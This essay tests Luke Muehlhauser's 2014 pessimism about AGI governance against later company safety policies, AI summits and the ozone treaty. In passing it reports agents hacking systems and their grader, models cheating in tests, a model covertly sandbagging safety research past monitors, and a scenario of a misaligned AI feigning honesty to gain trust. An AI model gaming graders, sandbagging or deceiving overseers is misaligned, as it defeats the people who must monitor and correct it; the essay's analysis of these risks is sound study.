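# Luke Muehlhauser's 2014 post "AGI outcomes and civilizational competence", judged against later events

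## What Muehlhauser wrote in 2014 and how it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that could do the broad range of work people do, rather than one task such as playing chess. One worry about AGI is technical. It is called the AGI control problem, and it asks how to get good outcomes from a system more capable than the people who run it. The other worry is that people may fail to solve a problem they could solve, because the government with the power to act has other priorities or because each company fears that a rival will get ahead. Luke Muehlhauser called this human side civilizational competence, meaning roughly how well societies and their institutions handle a problem of a given difficulty.

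In 2014 Muehlhauser was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that works on making smarter-than-human AI turn out well. That October he posted a short essay, *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence*, on MIRI's website. His verdict was that "This is not a civilization that should be playing with self-improving AGIs." He wrote that letting 21st-century humans wield one was roughly like putting a two-year-old in the driver's seat of a backhoe.

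Muehlhauser used "AGI" to mean a system that could pass something like Nilsson's employment test, which requires doing the jobs people are paid to do. He used "self-improving AGI" to mean one that raises its own capabilities, or those of its successors, by doing original research in computer science and robotics rather than by gathering more data or acquiring more computing power. He mostly used the two terms interchangeably because he expected self-improving systems to follow the first AGIs within decades at most.

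### The argument of the post

Most of the essay proposes research. Muehlhauser asked how anyone might study whether humanity can solve the control problem, and he suggested two steps. The first is to work out the problem's shape and difficulty, and the second is to ask whether civilization will be competent enough to handle a problem of that shape when it arrives. He warned that neither difficulty nor competence is really a single quantity, because the problem is partly technical and partly political, and different parts of a society are good at different things.

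He made three claims about difficulty, one of which is that AGI brings unprecedented control problems. He thought that safe self-improving AGI requires progress in philosophy, unlike safe autopilot software. No one has a track record of controlling something smarter than themselves either, and he compared the task to chimpanzees trying to get humans to reliably do what chimpanzees want.

Muehlhauser also claimed that there may be few chances to get AGI right. People usually master a technology by failing dozens or hundreds of times, and they are bad at getting something exactly right within the first five tries. He expected few tries with AGI because an arms race between nations or companies would reward speed over safety, and because progress might become rapid just when the new control problems began to matter.

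His remaining claim is that coordination would be hard because AGI is especially prone to positional externalities, situations in which payoffs depend on rank, so that each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off (his example was hockey players who go without helmets). In his argument, the arms race both uses up the time for trial and error and puts anyone who holds back alone at a disadvantage. He expected the prize to tempt somebody anyway, "whether Google or the NSA or China". Even if the first few teams were wise, he thought, building AGI would get easier over time for less wise ones.

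Muehlhauser gave much less support for the half of his argument about civilizational competence. He told two stories from meetings of well-connected people. At one, somebody proposed that countries copy each other's best policies, such as opt-out organ donation, and everybody agreed that this was obviously right and could never happen. At the other, economists laughed when he asked how to get policy-makers to adopt textbook economics. Two anecdotes about failure can't measure a civilization's competence, and he didn't claim they could. He deliberately didn't specify what was lacking. He wrote that his pessimism came from combining many rough models of how the world works, the way a person might judge whether self-driving taxis or a Mars colony will come first.

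Muehlhauser raised a good objection himself. Somebody in 1950 might well have predicted that humanity lacked the competence to avoid all-out nuclear war for half a century, but humanity avoided it, "if only barely", and might have the same luck or skill with AGI. He answered that he generally prefers to take the world at face value, and that AGI looks much harder than things societies routinely fail at. This rebuttal is weak, since the imaginary pessimist of 1950 was taking the world at face value too. A better answer would explain why the nuclear forecast failed and whether the reason applies to AGI. He came close to this in a footnote, where he asked whether competence at controlling a technology jumps when the technology does, but he didn't pursue the question.

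Muehlhauser argued that a civilization badly suited to surviving AGI should start earlier, try harder and spend more on that than on, say, smartphones. He compared it to a man who is 5'3" and wants to play in the NBA, who has to put more into basketball than into goals that suit him better. If Muehlhauser was wrong, and civilization would handle AGI as well as it handled the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, there might be more urgent work than the theory of safe AI.

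Muehlhauser's post can't be marked right or wrong as a single prediction, partly because it gives no number or deadline. He wrote that the actions needed were "so heroic that we're not going to see them on this planet" (a line borrowed from a political scientist talking about climate change), then softened it to "at least not anytime soon". He also wrote, "I won't be arguing for my own view in this post." And if people had taken his advice and put a lot of effort into the problem, a good outcome would not show that he had been wrong to worry.

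### An argument for hope, and three questions

A year earlier, though, Muehlhauser had put the matter in a form that events can get a grip on. Writing on the forum LessWrong in 2013, he asked whether the world's elite decision-makers could be trusted to handle the creation of human-level AI "just fine" without special efforts. He then sketched the case for saying yes. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, who did not necessarily endorse the details, and he made clear that he didn't endorse it himself. Slightly rearranged, it runs like this:

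1. Visible signals will probably come before human-level AI. New ideas often take years of tweaking to pay off, and performance in fields such as vision, speech and games had mostly improved along smooth curves.
2. Given such signals, elites will probably take safety measures. They acted on asteroids and put large resources into climate change, and AI threatens them personally in a way that climate change may not.
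3. Given safety measures, things will go fine. Leaders can find good experts with crude guides such as Nobel prizes, early AI systems can help to make later ones safe, and arms races are not insurmountable.

Muehlhauser replied to each step. He saw a greater than 10% chance that AI would arrive without visible signals. He wrote that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and he thought their safety measures would "likely be insufficient". In a follow-up the same year, *Elites and AI: Stated Opinions*, he gave his overall answer as "probably not".

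That answer requires little pessimism about the early steps. If we ignore the ways things might go well without any warning, the chance of a good outcome is the chance of signals, times the chance of measures given signals, times the chance that the measures suffice. If the first two are 85% each and the last is 40% (illustrative numbers, not his), the product is about 29%. Somebody with those beliefs would expect safety policies, summits and laws, and would still say "probably not".

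The existence of safety measures doesn't refute Muehlhauser, because he did not predict that elites would do nothing. AI systems have improved in public view for years, which rules out the worry that there would be no warning, but not his separate worry that progress would be rapid at the end.

What is left of the chain yields three questions to put to any safety measure:

- **Did a response come?** This tests whether warning leads to action at all.
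- **Does it hold when it is costly?** Muehlhauser's complaint was about the lack of *effective* action, and his argument about races gives a reason to expect trouble here. A rule that costs a company or a government nothing reveals little. The informative moment is when keeping the rule means losing ground to a rival, or money, or an ally.
- **Is it enough?** This is where he placed most of his doubt in so many words, and it is also the hardest to answer, because nobody knows how hard the control problem is. Clear failures can settle it in one direction. A quiet year settles very little in the other.

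### What others thought, and what MIRI found

In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, also studied this question for MIRI by looking at how policy-makers had handled past events that resembled the arrival of AGI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists the features he and MIRI looked for: a threat that arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time, little experience with it, a hard global coordination problem, the need for careful work in advance, strong personal incentives for policy-makers to act, and worldwide stakes.

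The case they described in most detail was the 2008 financial crisis. It hurt a very wide range of people, apparently including many of the powerful, yet nobody managed to recognize the problem, coordinate and prevent it. Sinick saw overconfidence among senior officials, who brushed aside Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive leverage, and risks that fell outside every agency's job description. He called the episode a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will handle AI well. The crisis is only loosely comparable to AI, because the coordination problem was mainly an American one, lives were rarely at stake, and some of the key figures collected large bonuses. Sinick also relied mostly on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder.

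Sinick's discussion of the Cuban missile crisis was shorter and in a way harsher. Leaders had every personal reason to avoid nuclear war, so weak incentives couldn't excuse their many poor decisions. He thought their conduct was evidence against elites handling AI well, even if the chance of all-out war was only about 1%, but he called this a guess from a shallow investigation. MIRI likewise drew no confident conclusions from the project, which had covered only a handful of cases. MIRI had also judged climate change too unlike AGI for much to be learned from it, yet Muehlhauser opened his 2014 essay with a quotation about climate change.

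Sinick was an optimist. In *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser quoted him pointing out that only two of more than ten thousand nuclear weapons had ever been used in war, and that AI threatens people whether or not they care about the far future. In one year, the same man drew hope from the nuclear record as a whole and alarm from its worst two weeks. Near misses can support either response, depending on whether one emphasizes that disaster was avoided or how close it came.

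The same collection contains a sharper disagreement about how many chances there would be to get AI control right. Paul Christiano, a researcher who expected AI to advance in stages, argued that each new control problem would follow slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes, and that developers would have strong commercial reasons to fix whatever control was failing. If he was right, Muehlhauser's claim about few chances is wrong, and developers may solve much of the problem by learning from their mistakes. The cryptographer Wei Dai also pictured steady progress, with apparent progress in safety alongside it, but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that there might be a "last-minute scramble by mainstream elites" to slow AI down, but that it would probably come too late to matter. On his view, a burst of official activity could still end in failure.

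The economist James Miller thought the race itself was the problem. Suppose the United States and China can each go slowly or quickly. Going quickly looks better for the United States whatever China does, either to win or to avoid losing, though both countries would prefer that both go slowly. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, without explaining why. Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, gave a more specific answer to pessimism. She argued that somebody gains from winning a war but nobody gains if AI gets out of control and kills everyone, so everyone has a strong incentive to solve the problem together. Her point works only if the racers believe in the danger, and a government that puts the risk at 1% and sees world dominance as the prize may still race.

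MIRI's leaders also debated this with outsiders in person. On October 27, 2013, they met Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of GiveWell, and two Stanford researchers, computer science graduate student Jacob Steinhardt and biophysics postdoc Dario Amodei. According to MIRI's published summary, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety issues and take useful action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's research fellow and best-known pessimist, thought it was hard. Amodei later co-founded the AI developer Anthropic and, as its chief executive, became one of the people whose response to safety issues they had been debating.

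Karnofsky went further in January 2014. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, he said that the world had been getting better at handling "weird emergencies". He argued that a richer society has more nonprofits and more people with the money and freedom to think about strange problems, and he cited MIRI's existence as evidence. Yudkowsky was doubtful. In 1939 the physicist Leó Szilárd had warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in a letter signed by Einstein, and the Manhattan Project followed. Yudkowsky had the impression that a letter from a modern Einstein would go unread. When pressed, he agreed that a richer world should be expected to cope better, but said he was wondering whether anyone could see evidence of it. There was little evidence to examine in 2014, but safety policies, government institutes and AI laws have since provided some.

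### What Muehlhauser believed later

Muehlhauser went on to lead AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. In July 2021 he published *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, addressed to people who give great weight to the far future. He described a possible "AI crunch time", when people would make the decisions that matter most for how advanced AI turns out. This time he gave dates, guessing that if the period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He also guessed that many of the most important decisions would be made by technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, by leading technology firms with very large computing resources, and perhaps by a few key semiconductor firms. As in 2014, he said he wouldn't argue for these guesses.

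The range is so wide that the outcome was likely to fall within it. The list of deciders is more useful because it shows whose conduct to watch. His examples of technology firms were Google, Microsoft and Amazon; he didn't name OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the leading developers of 2026. He also reported "very little consensus" among experienced people in his field about which goals were worth pursuing, and perhaps less than a few years before. This lack of consensus was a different kind of competence problem, among the people trying to solve the original one.

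By late 2024 he was blunter about the companies. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, as lukeprog, that frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks to humanity, had "inadequate" safety and security precautions, and needed substantial regulation. In a separate comment, in *All of lukeprog's Comments + Replies*, he said he thought success on AI was less likely than success on climate change.

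Muehlhauser has come closest to stating odds in a later note on the same forum, where, posting as lukeprog, he separated two views that the 2014 essay had not distinguished. Since 2010, his "inside view", meaning what his own model of the situation implies, had been that building superintelligence in circumstances much like today's would probably kill everybody or strip humanity of most of its power. His overall view, which also takes account of historical comparisons and other people's judgment, was "more agnostic" and hadn't consistently reached "probably". So he was less sure of doom than the 2014 essay's tone suggests. His inside view also assumes that circumstances stay much as they are, and safety policies, institutes and laws are meant to change them.

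In that note he listed company policies, government institutes, the draft European code of practice and export controls on chips as arguable examples of concrete progress, most of it the work of dozens of people over years behind the scenes. He named lack of political will as the greatest barrier to further progress. Oliver Habryka, a critic on the forum, replied that these efforts had probably done more harm than good overall. He thought, for instance, that the export controls were helping to drive the race between the United States and China. Habryka wasn't confident about this, but his objection broadens the question of whether a response is enough, since some responses may make matters worse.

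### How near AGI is in December 2026

Muehlhauser relied on a survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked top-cited AI scientists when AGI would arrive. The median answers gave it a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. No system could do all the jobs people are paid to do by the first of those dates, which is consistent with a 10% chance. More recent forecasts are much earlier than 2050. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander allowed for dates past 2045, partly in case he was "fundamentally wrong about everything", but he also gave a 25% chance by 2027 of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. That is an easier test than Nilsson's, since it leaves out jobs such as plumbing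 and nursing. On LessWrong, mo putera tallied answers from a self-selected group of 125 of Alexander's readers, among whom those working in forecasting, policy and safety gave the earliest median for that milestone, 2028. The self-improving part of Muehlhauser's definition is also no longer hypothetical, because developers already use AI systems for part of the research that goes into the next ones. He had allowed for a gap of up to some decades between the first AGI and a self-improving one, but the automation of AI research has begun before either exists.

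## Company safety policies and the race between developers

Muehlhauser used an example from hockey to explain why he expected a race. In a footnote to the MIRI post, he quoted the economist Robert Frank, who had taken the example from Thomas Schelling. A player without a helmet may see and hear slightly better, which gives him an edge. But if every player goes without one, nobody has an edge and everybody is more likely to get hurt. Almost all players would vote for a helmet rule in a secret ballot, yet they almost never wear helmets when the choice is theirs.

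James Miller saw the same trap in a race between the United States and China, and it can be drawn up for companies too. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 10, and each can keep or drop a safeguard that slows it down. If they make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one drops the safeguard, it gets ahead and takes 8. Dropping it also costs that developer 2 in expected accidents. (All these numbers are invented.)

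| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| **A drops it** | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Developer A does better by dropping the safeguard whatever B does. A gets 6 rather than 5 if B keeps the safeguard, and 3 rather than 2 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop it and get 3, instead of the 5 they would each get if both kept it. If the AI race works this way, we should expect voluntary safeguards to weaken over time and developers to say they would welcome a rule that binds everyone.

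The outcome depends heavily on how dangerous the developers think it is to drop the safeguard. A developer who puts the expected damage above 3 will keep it even if the rival doesn't. One who puts the damage at zero gets 5 whether both keep it or both drop it, and so has no reason to vote for a rule. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, told Wiblin in 2025 that the AI race isn't a coordination problem because too many of the people in it don't believe in the risks, or don't mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down. Karnofsky has a stake in this argument, because it defends working at a company that races and his wife is Anthropic's president. But if he is right, the hockey example is too optimistic, because some developers would vote against a rule requiring the safeguard.

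AI also differs from hockey because a careless developer endangers everyone, including its careful rival, while a player without a helmet mostly endangers himself. A developer that keeps a safeguard when others don't therefore gets less protection from it than a player gets from wearing a helmet when others don't.

### What the companies promised

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows the usual steps:

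1. The company names a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
2. It tests its models to see whether they have reached the threshold.
3. It matches the threshold with safeguards. Here they include filters on what the model will answer, checks on who gets exemptions, and security against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work).
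4. Somebody decides whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final call.

Competition puts pressure on developers at the fourth step. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but made many of the details more flexible. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. According to Firstpost, the company put this down to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

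Anthropic's reasoning in the new policy is close to the hockey example. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it had met a careless rival, because it thought one was likely.

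Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove a connection, and the company had other reasons to want a change, such as finding fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. Still, a promise to stop is easy to keep until the dangerous capability is near, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that point approached.

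Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model past its automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case it will match them. Neither condition covers the race Muehlhauser feared, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve.

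OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and in April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions would at least make any loosening public. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic complained that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to capabilities at its highest danger level. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

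Google DeepMind's policy changed in a similar way. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, allowed for pausing development or deployment if safeguards weren't ready. By February 2025, the company was presenting its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warning that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did.

Within about a year of each other, all three companies made their promises depend partly on their rivals' behavior, as one would expect from the hockey example.

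It is also hard to reconcile with what they had signed. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including these three, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. This promise was harder to keep than the promise to publish, and it made no exception for cases where a rival was careless. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with published policies, some of which had missed the deadline.

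### What the companies did

A company can weaken its promises without weakening its safeguards. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic committed to keeping or improving its existing protections against weapons misuse, and it added regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. It also began to publish safety goals with target dates. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met one of these goals almost three months early, though this is the company's own assessment. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them.

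Outside graders have been less impressed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict controls on AI, asked independent experts to grade eight developers for the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The experts used public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got some form of D. No company did better than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI smarter than people.

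In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues tested whether companies had kept their promises to the Biden administration. They scored 16 companies' public conduct against a rubric based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17% and most companies scored zero. The method counts only what companies disclose, so a firm with excellent but secret security would also score zero. Outsiders still couldn't rely on that firm's promise, because they couldn't check it.

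Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard checking can be. The company counts the threshold as met if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, probably because AI is doing much of the research, and looks set to accelerate further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the events of November. On November 9, Anthropic said it didn't consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The next day it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models. METR, which had read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, had calculated from the company's own figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed at that point.

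Under its current policy, Anthropic commits to ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development and outside review of its risk reports if the threshold is met, but it does not commit to stop development.

### When companies held back

Three weeks later, on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2013 had thought it fairly easy to rally people behind safety, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the large first stage of building a model. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he gave the main reasons as better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than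 a few months apart. By that description, Anthropic delayed while in the kind of close race for which its policy does not promise a delay.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the pause. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors clearly weren't alarmed. One LessWrong reader wondered whether the delay fell in a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that someone inside the company would blow the whistle on a fake pause.

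The staff transfers are harder to explain away because they take people off the work of improving the next model. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving later ones. He proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for everyone. As in the hockey example, the company would like a rule requiring everyone to accept a longer delay than it will accept alone, in this case about four to six times as long.

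Amodei's answer to the hockey example is a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. In the table's terms, dropping a safeguard is less profitable if the safeguard attracts talent or customers, and if the effect is large enough, the trap disappears. But he concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate and so a poor reason to speed up. The recruitment story is also Amodei's own account, and it fits easy practices better than demanding ones. For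 instance, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind is known to have copied the six-week delay within its first few days.

A joint decision avoids much of this problem, because neither company falls behind the other. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). Their models had helped to find weaknesses in cryptography, which the companies said posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. A research company gives up some prestige when it keeps a striking result quiet. But according to The New York Times, the National Security Agency had requested a pause in the research itself, and the two companies did not announce one. The agency's interest also makes it hard to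 say how voluntary their restraint was.

### A helmet rule for AI

Some AI leaders now publicly support limits on the whole industry, much as Schelling's players would have voted in secret for a rule requiring helmets. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry limits on AI development (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). On November 30, the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before going past each limit. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026).

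The limits are hard to define because nobody has a simple test for how capable a model is. Pachocki suggested basing them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If he is right, companies could obey the limit and keep racing by other means.

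Hockey also has a league that can impose a rule on every team, and AI developers have no such body. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) warns that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. The proposals are still evidence against Karnofsky's picture of the race, at least for two of the leading companies. They are easy to make, though, and neither company has promised to observe such limits if the others refuse.

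### Have there been only a few tries?

Muehlhauser claimed that there may be few chances to get AGI right. Developers have since released many models that failed often and in public, which seems at first to count against his claim. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests in which AI agents cheated in under 1% of runs with the best model and over 60% with the worst. The low rate suggests that developers can learn to reduce such failures, but the gap between models shows that one company's solution doesn't automatically reach other companies, or even all of its own models.

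Amodei argues for learning from failure in his September essay. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because people could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time, but he calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight. His main example is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The incident helped persuade Amodei that the whole industry should slow down, and Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's. Paul Christiano expected roughly this kind of learning from smaller failures.

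Lessons from weak systems may not carry over to one that could take control. Developers tend to catch and correct a weak system that misbehaves. Karnofsky pointed out to Wiblin that a capable AI with bad aims might do best by being helpful and honest for years, while people gave it more and more responsibility. If so, failures would become rarer as the danger grew, and developers would take this as a sign of success. OpenAI has already seen a mild form of the problem. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), it reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. The model was nowhere near taking control of anything, and OpenAI did find the behavior, but developers can't learn from this kind of failure until somebody notices it.

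Anthropic relies on this kind of learning in its own safety case. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current models, partly because of its experience with earlier ones. It lists as limitations of this argument that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Such experience is good evidence about a new model that is much like the last one, but much weaker evidence otherwise.

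Muehlhauser also expected few tries because progress might become rapid at the critical moment, and later events fit this expectation. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic has also told investors that it has in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Faster progress leaves developers less time to understand each failure before they build something stronger, though it doesn't reduce the number of failures they see.

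## International summits, government safety institutes and the growth of the field

AI developers work in several countries, so a rule for all of them would probably have to come from governments acting together. Muehlhauser's post mentions one problem that governments did solve this way, the use of CFCs. These gases, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. But the post opens with David Victor, a professor of international relations, who doubted that the world would do what it takes to stop global warming at 2 degrees Celsius.

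### What made the ozone treaty work

In 1987 two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which bound them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They soon tightened this to a full phase-out. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, which made staying out less profitable. In 1990 the richer members agreed to help developing countries pay for the switch, and China and India, which had held back, joined within two years. Having substitutes also helped, because DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could expect to sell them.

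Muehlhauser's post on MIRI's website pointed readers to a chapter by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compared the Montreal Protocol with Kyoto, the 1997 climate treaty. Sunstein argued that countries accepted Montreal largely out of self-interest. The United States expected to prevent so many skin cancers that the benefits of cutting CFCs would have exceeded the costs even if it had acted alone, while it expected Kyoto to cost much more than it gained. Cutting CFCs also didn't put a country far behind its rivals. For both reasons, ozone was an easier problem than the race Muehlhauser feared.

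The treaty's members also had time to correct a mistake. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains that hydrofluorocarbons, one group of substitutes, don't harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the planet. Countries agreed to cut back on them in 2016, almost thirty years after the original treaty. Muehlhauser doubted that AGI would leave so much time to correct mistakes.

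The ozone layer is recovering, though the size of the Antarctic hole still varies from year to year. The US weather and oceans agency, NOAA (2026), reported in November that unusual weather had made the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. It could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). WMO cites official projections from a 2022 assessment that ozone will return to 1980 levels around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that space debris and rising emissions of chemicals used as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

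Victor's pessimism about the climate looks sound so far. The UN Environment Programme projects 2.8 degrees of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6 degrees if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). It now regards a breach of the more ambitious 1.5-degree limit as inevitable. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the world would have to cut emissions by 45% by 2035 to keep the breach as small as possible, but current pledges add up to 11–15%.

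Limiting warming to two degrees is still technically possible. *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares* (Anderson, 2026) describes an optimistic UN scenario in which countries carry out all their plans and net-zero pledges, and warming peaks at about 1.8 degrees. Governments have taken some action, and emissions growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since, according to Carbon Brief. A partial response to climate change is worth having because every tenth of a degree avoided means less damage, but it may be worth much less with AGI if the outcome depends on whether people keep control at all.

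### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to study the risks together and keep meeting, but did not commit to any limits. The summit also launched what became the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before release.

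Governments came closest to agreeing on limits in Seoul in May 2024, at the summit where companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work out shared thresholds for severe risks, such as those from a model that could evade human oversight or help someone make chemical or biological weapons. China attended but didn't sign. The ministers hoped to develop the thresholds further at the next summit, in France.

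France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and wider access to AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that contained no risk thresholds, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. Britain complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security, so its refusal wasn't a rejection of AI safety. By contrast, US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Dario Amodei called the meeting a "missed opportunity".

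India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, produced the widest agreement. Nearly 90 countries and international organizations endorsed a declaration that dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI, this time including the United States, Britain and China. Leading developers promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. The declaration and the promises were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

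Compared with the ozone treaty, the summits have produced very little that would restrain anybody:

| Feature of the Montreal Protocol | AI summits, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|
| Binding cuts | Absent. Every summit declaration is voluntary. |
| Trade measures against outsiders | Absent. American controls on chip exports hold back a rival, but they don't reward countries for joining an agreement. |
| Money to help countries comply | Absent. Countries have no limits to comply with. |
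| Available substitutes | Mostly absent. Narrower AI can do some of the work people want from AGI. |
| Shared scientific assessment | Present, in the International AI Safety Report. |

The lack of a substitute may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. DuPont could stop making CFCs and still sell coolants. For a company that wants to build AGI, the equivalent substitute would be an AGI known to be safe, and nobody can make one without solving the control problem.

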